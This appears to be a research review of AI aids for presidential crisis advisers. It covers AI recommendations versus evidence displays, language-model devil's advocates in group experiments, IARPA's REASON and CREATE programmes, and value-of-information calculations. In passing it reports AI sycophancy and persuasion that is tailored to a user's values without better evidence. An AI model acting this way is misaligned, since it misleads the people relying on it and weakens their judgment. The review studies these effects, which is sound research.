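A simple calculation with Le and colleagues' figures suggests that recommendations should produce more correct answers than evidence on every price if the model is right more than about 76 per cent of the time. People with a recommendation were 6.6 percentage points more likely to agree with the model when it was right, while people with evidence on every price were 20.6 points less likely to agree when it was wrong. The calculation assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer went on to find the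 right one, which favours the evidence group because there were two other prices to choose from. The two designs would then produce equally many correct answers at about 76 per cent accuracy, because 0.76 × 6.6 is about the same as 0.24 × 20.6.

If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, people would give the correct answer about 77 per cent of the time with a recommendation and 73 per cent with evidence. This assumes that they would treat a better model in the same way, which they might not. But differences in model accuracy explain much of the disagreement between experiments, because people gain a lot from doubting a machine that researchers have made wrong half the time.

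### Effort and who benefits

People may dislike designs that make them think. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Ratings for trust and preference were also slightly lower, but these differences were not statistically significant. Preference and performance conflicted more clearly across individuals, as those who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Designs that require more effort don't always slow people down, however. People took much longer with evidence alone in the word puzzles, but not in the house-price task.

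Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoyed hard thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent among people who scored high on this trait. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. But with cognitive forcing, both groups did much better at the easier part of the task, finding the right ingredient.

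A president who enjoys argument might benefit most from a challenge aid, while one who doesn't might stop using it. Nobody can make a president comply with cognitive forcing, such as waiting 30 seconds or writing down an answer first. It is more practical for advisers and warning officers, who work under rules.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

An aid can change advisers' decisions without affecting their trust in it, so asking whether they trust it is no substitute for measuring how their decisions change, even though asking is much easier. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it adapted its arguments to their values and personal circumstances but kept the evidence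 and recommended ranking the same.

With this tailoring, 59 per cent of participants reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35 per cent without it, and they moved closer to the AI's ranking. Their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness, correctness and intelligence did not change detectably, but they reported feeling more influenced, so they were at least partly aware of the effect. A challenge aid tailored to a president's values could make its objections more persuasive without making them any better, and a survey about trust might not detect this.

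People's ratings of advice can also change when their decisions don't. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rated the same advice lower when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much. In an experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), by contrast, explanations raised people's trust in an AI and also raised their share of correct answers from 68 to 74 per cent. Anyone testing a challenge aid would still have to measure both trust and performance, by recording the advisers' judgments before and after they used it.

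### When nobody can check the answer

The researchers could check the answers to most of these tasks. They knew which ingredient had the most carbohydrate and which price range each house belonged to. A president's advisers can't look up an adversary's reason for moving its launchers, and historians may still be arguing about it decades later. There have been too few nuclear crises to work out how often an aid's recommendations are right, so a president couldn't know whether the aid's accuracy was above or below the 76 per cent in the house-price calculation.

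This weakens the case for giving recommendations more than the case for showing evidence. The advisers can at least check a report that warheads have left the store by asking for another satellite picture, which they can't do for an estimate that launch preparation is 70 per cent likely. But they would still find it hard to tell whether an aid's choice of evidence had misled them, as it misled everyone about the house.

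The stock-ranking task had no single right answer, which makes it closer to a political judgment. The experiment could show that people moved towards the AI's view, but not whether they were better off for it. Researchers who test a challenge aid on a realistic crisis will have the same difficulty unless they write the adversary's true intentions into the scenario.

Advisers may also need to admit that they don't know yet. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six difficult questions about films and could always decline to answer. With access to an AI's advice, they almost stopped declining, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them seek and follow the advice less, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. In the border war, the same effect could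 lead a leader to order a strike tonight instead of waiting for the satellite pass at dawn. The AI in these experiments gave answers, so it is unclear whether an aid that gave only evidence would have the same effect.

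## Language models as devil's advocates in group experiments

A president usually hears a challenge in front of other advisers, whose reactions affect whether anyone takes it seriously. Researchers have begun using language models to argue against the prevailing view in group discussions. In the most promising experiment, groups with a model's help chose correctly far more often than groups without it. But the model also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members, so its arguments may have contributed little to the improvement. In experiments with people, those assigned to dissent have generally helped groups less than those who actually disagreed.

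### When people only play the part

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk as evidence that devil's advocacy improves group decisions. It adds that the improvement might come from the structure the technique gives to a discussion rather than the disagreement itself.

The technique also has drawbacks. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that middle managers made better strategic decisions with devil's advocacy but accepted them less. That matters in a crisis, because the advisers who lose the argument may have to carry out the decision. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) studied 25 groups working on a loosely defined planning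 task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which someone also puts forward a counterproposal, but they took longer to finish their plans.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected a deeper problem, that everybody knows the advocate is acting. Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, groups of four considered how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. The members were separated by partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could show each participant scripted messages in place of the others' real ones. Every participant favoured a low award, under $150,000, and saw two others agree. The fourth member either also agreed, argued for a high award out of conviction, or argued for it because the experimenter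 had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position. The devil's advocate may therefore have hardened their view.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether it mattered what a devil's advocate really believed. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Some groups didn't know the advocate's opinion, some knew the advocate disagreed with the assigned argument, and some knew the advocate agreed with it. Knowing the advocate's opinion made no difference. Participants produced more solutions, and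 more creative ones, only when the dissenter had spoken up without being asked.

These experiments measured people's thoughts and ideas, not the quality of their decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that more creative solutions aren't necessarily better, and that reading a contrary opinion on one's own may differ from arguing about it in a group.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with real discussions among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups started out unanimous and others were split, and some of each used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation, perhaps because people who feel less sure look harder at the other side.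 In a review of their own experiments, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) concluded that assigned dissent also reduces this bias, but by less than real disagreement does.

The two kinds of dissent may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a choice that is going badly. Groups with both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate escalated less over a series of financial decisions. If advisers behave similarly, a devil's advocate would help least when they all agree, even though that is when a leader is most likely to want one.

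### Facts that only one adviser knows

A group can also make a bad decision because its members never pool what they know. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a task that a group can solve only by combining facts that are each known to only one member.

The imaginary border war can be turned into one. Suppose all the advisers start out suspicious, putting the chance that the adversary will strike first at 50 per cent, and all know that the launchers have moved and the adversary's leaders are in bunkers. With the likelihoods used earlier, those two reports raise the chance to 65 per cent. Only the foreign minister knows about the quiet offer of talks, which would lower it to 41 per cent. Only the top general knows that the adversary hasn't called up its reserves, which would lower it to 45 per cent. If every adviser would support a strike of their own when the chance is above 30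 per cent, they would all support one based on what they know individually. If the minister and the general shared their information, the chance would fall to 24 per cent, and all the advisers should want to wait.

In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus showed how badly groups pool information. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option, but only 18 per cent did when the researchers divided it among them. Groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows, partly because more people can bring it up. Members are also more likely to mention facts that support their own preference.

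Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps groups make decisions. Groups of three students chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The researchers divided the information so that the best candidate looked mediocre on each member's sheet, then formed groups based on which candidate each member preferred.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
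|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups did better with a dissenter even when the dissenter was wrong, though that difference was only just statistically significant. Disagreement led them to mention 71 per cent of the available facts instead of 54 per cent, and to talk for 26 minutes on average instead of 15. One of the unanimous groups compared preferences and picked its favourite without mentioning any facts. The researchers couldn't assign opinions at random, so people who preferred the best candidate may have differed in other ways too. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from disagreement, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think that was because the earlier study's method of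 creating it worked poorly.

According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, human devil's advocates also improved teams' decisions on hidden-profile tasks but caused more personal friction, and the benefit may shrink as the task gets harder.

### A machine that argued with another machine

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of a language model in this role. Its 350 participants formed 120 groups, usually of three. Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members made their own predictions, saw a recommendation from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted.

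The researchers deliberately made RiskComp's advice poor by training it without data on Black defendants with few previous offences. Its advice was correct for 37.5 per cent of those defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others in the experiment, or about 56 per cent overall.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had one of four versions, all based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each version opposed either the group's majority or RiskComp, and either posted three criticisms at the start or joined in throughout. The two versions that joined in throughout replied only when someone gave a reason for agreeing with their target.

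Only the version that opposed RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.27. Since the researchers tested four versions, one result this close to the threshold for significance could easily be due to chance. Opposing the group's majority, which is what a devil's advocate traditionally does, had no significant effect on accuracy. The groups that did best also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so advisers might reject a version that was helping them.

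If a president ever uses a recommendation engine, this experiment gives some reason to pair it with a program that argues against each recommendation. But RiskComp, like the model in the house-price experiment, was wrong unusually often, so the experiment favoured any aid that made people doubt it.

### A facilitator that didn't know the answer

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden profile task and a newer model, GPT-5. The 414 participants worked in 138 groups of three, and each group had to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Participants knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each participant saw four attributes that the whole group saw and two that only they saw.

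Candidate A had four exceptional ratings, and B and C had three each. But one member's sheet showed only three of A's, another's showed B's three, and the last showed C's three along with A's fourth, for research collaborations. If each member described only their favourite, the candidates would tie, and the member who favoured C had no obvious reason to mention the rating that would break the tie.

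A third of the groups worked without a facilitator. Another third had a shared facilitator that posted messages to everyone. In the remaining groups, each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. The facilitator could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It had no access to the candidates' ratings until someone mentioned them.

The software decided when to speak as follows:

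1. Every ten seconds, it checked the chat for new messages.
2. If there was one, GPT-5 scored how helpful a summary, a nudge and a devil's advocate message would each be at that moment, from 0 to 100.
3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message, in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the software stayed silent.
4. If anyone had posted in the meantime, it threw the message away and started again.

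The score for a devil's advocate message went up when members agreed quickly and nobody objected. It went down if members were already disagreeing, if the discussion had just begun, or if the software had argued with them in the last five messages. When the software objected, it named the group's apparent favourite and gave reasons for choosing someone else. A crisis aid would need similar restraint, because a president would soon stop reading messages from a program that objected to everything.

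Without help, 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (57 per cent) with a shared facilitator and the same number with private facilitators. The odds of success were 2.7 times as high with either kind of help (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 6.3). The facilitators therefore probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. An earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, which Córdova and colleagues cite, found that a language model led groups to share more information but didn't reliably make them more accurate.

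### What the devil's advocate contributed

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from devil's advocacy, because every assisted group had all three kinds of help available. To find out, researchers would have to give some groups only the objections and others only the summaries or nudges.

The summaries seem to account for much of the facilitator's effect. Nearly every participant with a facilitator saw one. The devil's advocate reached 76 per cent of those with a shared facilitator and 56 per cent of those with a private one, yet both kinds of group were equally accurate. The summaries also listed how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. The number of exceptional ratings determined the right answer, so the software was in effect tallying the evidence for the group. Nobody can tally evidence this way in a nuclear crisis, because there is no rule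 for how many reassuring reports outweigh an alarming one.

The devil's advocate was also less needed than it would be among like-minded advisers. The members' sheets pointed to three different candidates, and one member's sheet pointed to the right one, so most groups probably began with a real disagreement. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that the task would have been harder if everyone had leaned towards the same wrong candidate.

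Assisted groups may have done better partly because their members agreed more often. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose A, and assisted groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. They also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement, although the software was meant to prevent premature consensus. In 15 of the unaided groups, every member had seen enough to work out that A was best, but only nine of those groups voted unanimously for A. Among groups with private facilitators, ten of 12 such groups did. This kind of help would matter less to an American president, who doesn't need the advisers to be unanimous.

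Some groups chose the correct option, A, by luck. In 11 assisted and eight unaided groups, no member had seen enough to put A ahead, but six of the assisted groups and one of the unaided groups chose it anyway. Without these 19 groups, the assisted groups still did better, with 46 of 81 choosing correctly, compared with 14 of 38 unaided groups.

Groups with a shared facilitator revealed more of the facts about A that only one member knew, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, not significantly more than unaided groups. Participants liked the shared facilitator better, and some with private ones disliked that each member got different messages. Advisers in a crisis might be even more suspicious of a program that sent their rivals different messages.

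### Three seniors and a junior

Unlike advisers, the members of those groups were equals. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three seniors and one junior. They assigned the roles at random and labelled every chat message with the sender's rank. The participants believed that the seniors could award the junior a bonus.

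Each group made two business decisions, choosing a team leader and a contractor. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with bold choices, so the junior usually disagreed with everyone else. Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a program based on OpenAI's GPT-4o questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other half, the program did this too, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel, and the program's own objections were partly meant to disguise the junior's.

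| Average for juniors | No AI | Machine's objections | Reworded private dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Psychological safety here means feeling free to disagree. The private channel was supposed to increase it, but juniors who had the channel felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied. They didn't send more messages, and although they typed more, that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors used each program, so the exact averages mean little, but the channel clearly didn't have the intended effect.

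The interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did the junior no harm when the program raised its own objections, but when it reworded a message from the junior, the junior watched the seniors dismiss the opinion without knowing whose it was. Juniors also had to wait for the program's next turn, and by then the discussion might have moved on.

Juniors were happier when the AI presented only its own arguments, and one felt less alone in disagreeing. This fits Nemeth's point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single challenger can free others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong. But these juniors didn't type more than they had without AI, so it may have made dissent more comfortable without increasing it.

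Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the decisions were good. Neither task had a right answer, and only the participants rated the outcomes. About 80 per cent of the decisions matched what the seniors wanted. In a crisis, a junior official might similarly leave the meeting pleased that somebody had raised the objections, even though the president did what the senior advisers had wanted.

### The fit with a crisis cabinet

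The hidden profile resembles a crisis in one important way, because a foreign minister and a general also receive different reports. The chats were short too, with a median of under eight minutes. But the participants were strangers typing about a job candidate, whereas cabinet members talk aloud and have alliances and grudges that a program reading a transcript might miss.

Secrecy is a bigger difference. Participants in the hiring task kept facts to themselves because nobody had asked or they didn't see the point of mentioning them. A general may keep quiet because others in the room aren't cleared to know, and a nudge won't change that. The shared facilitator also had a list of which member held private information on which topics, though not the ratings. A crisis aid could have a similar list only if some office knew what every adviser had been told, and secrecy rules exist partly to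 prevent that. The private facilitators knew only their own user's topics and did just as well, so an aid may not need the full list.

One of the juniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment wondered who would be responsible if an AI reworded an adviser's dissent and its words changed the decision. A more immediate problem for a president is that nobody could answer questions about the objection. A president who reads on a screen that the warheads may not have moved needs to know whether the doubt comes from the official who reads the satellite pictures or from a program with no evidence. The adviser might also make the same point aloud, and the president would then count one opinion twice, as with the repeated bunker report.

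Rank would probably matter even more in a nuclear crisis than it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because a president can end an adviser's career, whereas the seniors in the experiment could offer only a small bonus. The three seniors also agreed with each other, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when the most powerful person is undecided and wants to hear objections.

A crisis usually has no known right answer, and Córdova and colleagues say whether a facilitator would help with such decisions is an open question. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, offer some evidence from design, which also has no single right answer. They asked 45 students to redesign a website where residents report potholes and other local problems. After a first attempt, some students reviewed their own work, some followed written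 prompts for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and some faced an AI that voiced those people's objections in a deliberately hostile tone.

Students who used the prompts or the AI reconsidered more than those who had only reviewed their work, and made more improvements to their existing ideas. The AI raised more conflicting views than the prompts did, and students who used it came up with more new ideas and discarded more. The researchers counted changes, so the results don't establish that the final designs were better. But if a page of written prompts has much of the same effect, a cabinet could get some of the benefit without letting a language model listen to its meetings.

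### Whether a machine's dissent is authentic

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without endangering anyone's standing in the group. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) points out that human devil's advocates risk losing their colleagues' acceptance, so using a model does spare people an unpleasant job. But the model Chiang and colleagues used argued against whatever target the researchers had given it. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the contrary view, so these assigned objections don't qualify, whether or not a language model can hold views.

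Nemeth's experiments suggest that listeners care whether the dissent was assigned, since even a devil's advocate known to believe the argument did no better. Nemeth's explanation is that there is no point in trying to change the mind of someone who is playing a part. The seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment similarly complained that the machine's position seemed to shift with the group's consensus. By this reasoning, a president would discount a program that always objects, much as Israeli officers could discount a unit whose job was to disagree.

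A designer could try to make the dissent more authentic by asking the model for its own assessment before telling it what the advisers think. The model would then object only if its assessment differed from theirs, so an objection would carry some information. The advisers could ask what evidence would change the assessment, and later check whether that evidence did change it. The model could still drop its objection as soon as the president argued back, because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want.

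The other difficulty is that a model that gives its own opinion on whether to strike is recommending an action. A challenge aid could therefore limit its opinions to what the adversary is doing. For example, it might estimate a 10 per cent chance of a first strike by the adversary when the advisers estimate 65 per cent.

Researchers could test how much authenticity matters by extending Nemeth's method. They could give every group the same objection but tell different groups that it came from a colleague who believed it, a colleague assigned to argue it, a program told to object, or a program that had reached its view independently. Neither Córdova and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues compared their programs with a human dissenter, though some of Lee and colleagues' participants said they might have paid more attention to the messages if they had thought a person wrote them.

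An aid could also look for authentic dissent among the advisers. Before a meeting, each adviser could privately estimate the chance of a first strike, and the aid could show the president the range of answers. Everyone would know about this procedure, unlike the secret channel in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and the figures would be the advisers' own. In a group of six, the president might guess who gave an outlying figure, but could then ask that person to explain it. If all six gave the same figure, the president might hear objections only from the machine.

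## Software that points analysts to missing evidence

A president's advisers may also all be unaware of a fact, either because it is in a report that nobody has read or because nobody has collected it. In 2023 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, invited proposals for software that would find overlooked reports and show them to analysts. It has published no results. An earlier IARPA programme helped people write better-reasoned reports, at least on test problems.

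### A grammar checker for arguments

The 2023 programme is called REASON, short for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online. The official programme page, IARPA's *REASON*, compares the planned software to a grammar checker. An analyst working on a draft presses a button and gets comments on its evidence and reasoning. The call for proposals, which HSToday reprinted, set three tasks for the software:

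1. Find relevant evidence, for or against, that the draft doesn't use.
2. Find strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning.
3. Turn these findings into comments that help the analyst improve the report.

Steven Rieber, who managed the programme, gave an example in DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*. The software finds a report the analyst had missed that counts against a claim in the draft. The analyst reads it and lowers the stated confidence. In the imaginary border war, a draft might argue that the adversary is preparing a first strike, and the software might turn up an old cable about a time when the launchers left their bases and nothing followed.

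Rieber had trained analysts in structured techniques such as ACH and noticed that they seldom had time to use them. REASON was supposed to add no work. Its comments could even come from an automated version of a structured technique, and the analyst could use whichever comments seemed helpful.

IARPA did not want the software to write the analysis. Rieber told DefenseScoop that a program that wrote whole reports would have to be "just about perfect", because its mistakes could reach national leaders, whereas an analyst can discard a bad comment from the software. In early 2023, Rieber also thought machines were a long way from competing with expert analysts. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this second reason is now much weaker.

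The first reason still holds, but only for the comments an analyst sees, because nobody can discard a comment the software failed to make. People who see no red underlining tend to assume their spelling is right, and an analyst who gets only minor comments may likewise assume there is no serious evidence against the report.

### The Iraq weapons failure

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) justified the REASON programme by pointing to the mistaken intelligence on Iraq. A presidential commission found in 2005 that almost all American information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. People discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never received the evidence that Curveball was a fabricator. *Individuals vs. BARD*, a paper from IARPA's earlier programme, also cites the Iraq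 reports as a reason for seeking such software.

Software like REASON might have prevented part of this failure. It could have flagged that many claims depended on one person, as with the three versions of the bunker report in the border war. It could also have shown a report of doubts about Curveball to an analyst who hadn't read it. But anyone who discounted the contrary evidence had already seen it, and a program that comments on drafts can't make officials pass a warning to policymakers.

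### How IARPA planned to test it

In its answers to 168 questions from potential bidders, IARPA said each round of tests would have about 25 problems. For each draft report, the software could list up to eight pieces of additional evidence, with the most important first. Judges would score each piece for relevance and give less credit for repetition. They would then compare the list with the best one they could assemble from their own search and all the teams' results. The software would search at least 25 years of news from at least 20 major outlets, and later a classified collection that its developers could not see.

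The software could also list up to eight strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. It had to distinguish a well-reasoned draft from one that was merely well written or persuasive, which is hard for people too.

Each of the programme's two phases was to end with a "final exam" in which people wrote reports and raters scored them on sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. This would have been the most informative test, because a comment can be correct and still not help anyone. But the scores might have been unreliable. *Better Together*, a study in which raters judged 64 reports from the earlier programme, concluded that people can apply such standards reliably only by pooling their ratings.

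One bidder offered software that could also describe evidence missing from the collection that would strengthen or weaken a claim. IARPA replied that answers could cite only what was in the collection. This made the answers easier to score, but a crisis aid would need to describe missing evidence too. In the border war, for example, nobody has seen a picture of the warhead store since noon, and searching old documents won't produce one.

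IARPA planned two phases, of 24 and 18 months. Proposals were due in May 2023, so if work began late that year, the programme would last into 2027. In August 2026 IARPA's programme page still listed no research teams or results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere by late 2026. The public record therefore doesn't show whether anyone built the software or whether it works.

*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes a similar test in cybersecurity. Researchers deliberately damaged security reports, for instance by cutting the explanation of how the observations led to the conclusion, or by removing words such as "because" and "therefore". They then checked whether a language model's comments covered the points in a set of reference reviews. An intelligence agency could remove a crucial piece of contrary evidence from an old report and see whether the software finds it.

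### What CREATE found

REASON's predecessor was CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation). *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a four-and-a-half-year effort that began in January 2017, but IARPA says it ended in February 2020. Four university-led teams built programs to help people, mostly in groups, reason about intelligence problems.

Co-Arg, from George Mason University, came closest to pointing out missing evidence. In one of its training examples, users consider whether a sect called Hakka has chemical weapons. Making them would require expertise, materials and money. A source has reported that one member has a chemistry degree, which is some evidence of expertise. If there is no evidence about money, users have to enter an assumption about it, and the final report lists missing information that might improve the answer. An analyst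 in the border war could similarly list what a first strike would require, such as warheads on the launchers and orders to the crews, and see which of these nobody had checked. However, users first had to learn Co-Arg's method, and Boicu and colleagues found that teaching it to volunteers in a couple of hours was a significant challenge.

A team led by Syracuse University tested whether people reason better with a fixed procedure or with more freedom by comparing three groups. One had no help, one followed a structured technique with steps in a set order, and one used the team's own program, TRACE, which supported the same kind of work without prescribing the order. The TRACE users produced the best reasoning. This suggests that a challenge aid should let advisers start with their doubts instead of making them follow fixed steps.

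The team interviewed nine current and former analysts while designing TRACE, but recruited the experiment's participants online from members of the public with at least a bachelor's degree. In 40 cases across two of the problems, people in a control group could write comments on the source documents, which the researchers had not intended. If that helped them reason, the experiment may have understated TRACE's advantage.

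The University of Melbourne's team tested its platform, SWARM, with professional analysts. According to *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), groups using the platform wrote reports that scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for reasoning than those the analysts wrote with their organisations' usual methods. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the average report written on the platform would have scored higher than about 91 per cent of the others. The platform combined group work with a new structured technique, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

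Both trials measured how well analysts reasoned, not whether they reached the right answer. The British analysts trained in ACH had reasoned better in some ways without becoming more accurate. Heuer argued in 2009 that reasoning was the fairer measure because a single probability is hard to mark right or wrong. But with many estimates, researchers can check whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

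The CREATE trials also offer little evidence about finding missing facts. In *Better Together*, raters judged 64 reports by users of the Melbourne platform, but the problems those users worked on came with all the information needed to solve them.

IARPA illustrates CREATE's value with a report on ways for Australia to relax its COVID-19 restrictions. About 100 researchers used SWARM to write it in three weeks. IARPA calls that a quick turnaround, but the Cuban missile crisis lasted less than two weeks.

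### Which question to answer first

An aid that can't supply a missing fact could still help advisers decide which fact to look for. A long list of unanswered questions might overwhelm them, so the aid would need to rank the questions. Friedman and Zeckhauser's idea of responsiveness describes how far new information could move an estimate. The value of information measures how much knowing the answer before choosing would reduce the decision's expected loss.

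Suppose there is a 10% chance that the adversary is preparing an attack, and the president must hold steady or raise the alert level. The losses in the table are invented and have no particular unit.

| | Loss if attack preparation is real | Loss if it isn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold steady | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Raise the alert | 40 | 10 | 13 |

Holding steady has the lower expected loss. Raising the alert would be better only if the chance of attack preparation rose above one in seven.

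A satellite will photograph the warhead store at dawn. Suppose the picture has an 80 per cent chance of correctly showing whether the preparation is real, both when it is and when it isn't.

1. There is a 26 per cent chance that the picture will be alarming (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). The chance of attack preparation would then rise to 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or 31 per cent, and the president should raise the alert.
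2. There is a 74 per cent chance that it will be reassuring. The chance of attack preparation would then fall to 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or about 3 per cent, and the president should hold steady.
3. If the president follows the picture, the expected loss is 0.08 × 40 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 7.

The picture lowers the expected loss from 10 to 7, so it is worth 3 before counting the loss from waiting. A perfect check would lower the loss to 4, so no answer to this question can be worth more than 6.

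A check that was right only 60 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because even an alarming result would raise the chance of attack preparation to just one in seven, the point at which the two options are equally good. More generally, a question is worth nothing if no answer to it could change the choice.

An aid could use the same arithmetic to rank several questions. The waiting costs and reliability figures here are also invented.

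| Question | How often the answer is right | Value | Cost of waiting | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have warheads left the store? (Satellite at dawn) | 80% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Did last year's exercise fall on the same dates? | 70% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| What does an allied embassy's source say? (Two days) | 90% | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Have the launchers moved again? | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The embassy's source is the most reliable but takes too long to be much use. The satellite picture ranks highest, but the advisers lose nothing by looking up the exercise dates, so they should do that before deciding whether to wait until dawn for the picture. If the dates don't match, the picture will be worth 3.9. If they do, it will be worth only 0.3, which is less than the loss from waiting. This assumes that errors in the two checks are independent.

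### Why the numbers are guesswork

In a real crisis nobody would know these figures, and errors in them can change the ranking completely. One group of advisers earlier put the chance at 3 per cent. At that figure the dawn picture is worth nothing, because they would hold steady whatever it showed. At the more suspicious group's 24 per cent, it is worth 3.2.

The losses are even harder to set, because they depend on how bad a president thinks a nuclear war would be compared with a needless alert. If both losses from a real attack were ten times as large, the president should raise the alert whatever the picture showed, so the picture would again be worth nothing.

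The reliability of a check also depends on the adversary. An adversary who knows when the satellite passes can move the warheads afterwards, or drive empty trucks out of the store to look threatening. The calculation also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, although a higher alert level, or a check that meant flying a reconnaissance aircraft along the border, might frighten the adversary into attacking.

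To calculate the value of a question, a challenge aid has to compare the expected losses of the options. Showing the president that comparison would amount to recommending the option with the lowest loss, which a challenge aid is not supposed to do.

A simpler aid could avoid the numbers. For each unanswered question, it could prompt the advisers to say what they would do if the answer were yes and if it were no. If they would do the same thing either way, they could stop waiting for that answer. If they disagreed about what to do, they could settle that while waiting for the satellite.

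## The quality of hypotheses and objections from language models

In the largest recent test, a model used as a judge rated hypotheses from the best language models above ones drawn from experts' reports. But the test didn't check whether the models' lists included the right explanation, and none of its cases were military. Language models are also prone to sycophancy, which is a serious fault in a program meant to challenge its user.

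### Cases with the conclusions removed

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoArena, which tests whether models can suggest explanations before anyone has reached a conclusion. Just over a third of its 988 cases come from company filings, reports on computer failures and official accident investigations. The rest come from research in biomedicine, machine learning and social science.

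Accident reports normally state the cause, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each report without the cause, the recommendations or phrases such as "contributed to". The timeline, instrument readings and state of the equipment remained. A second program checked that the rewritten reports did not reveal the cause.

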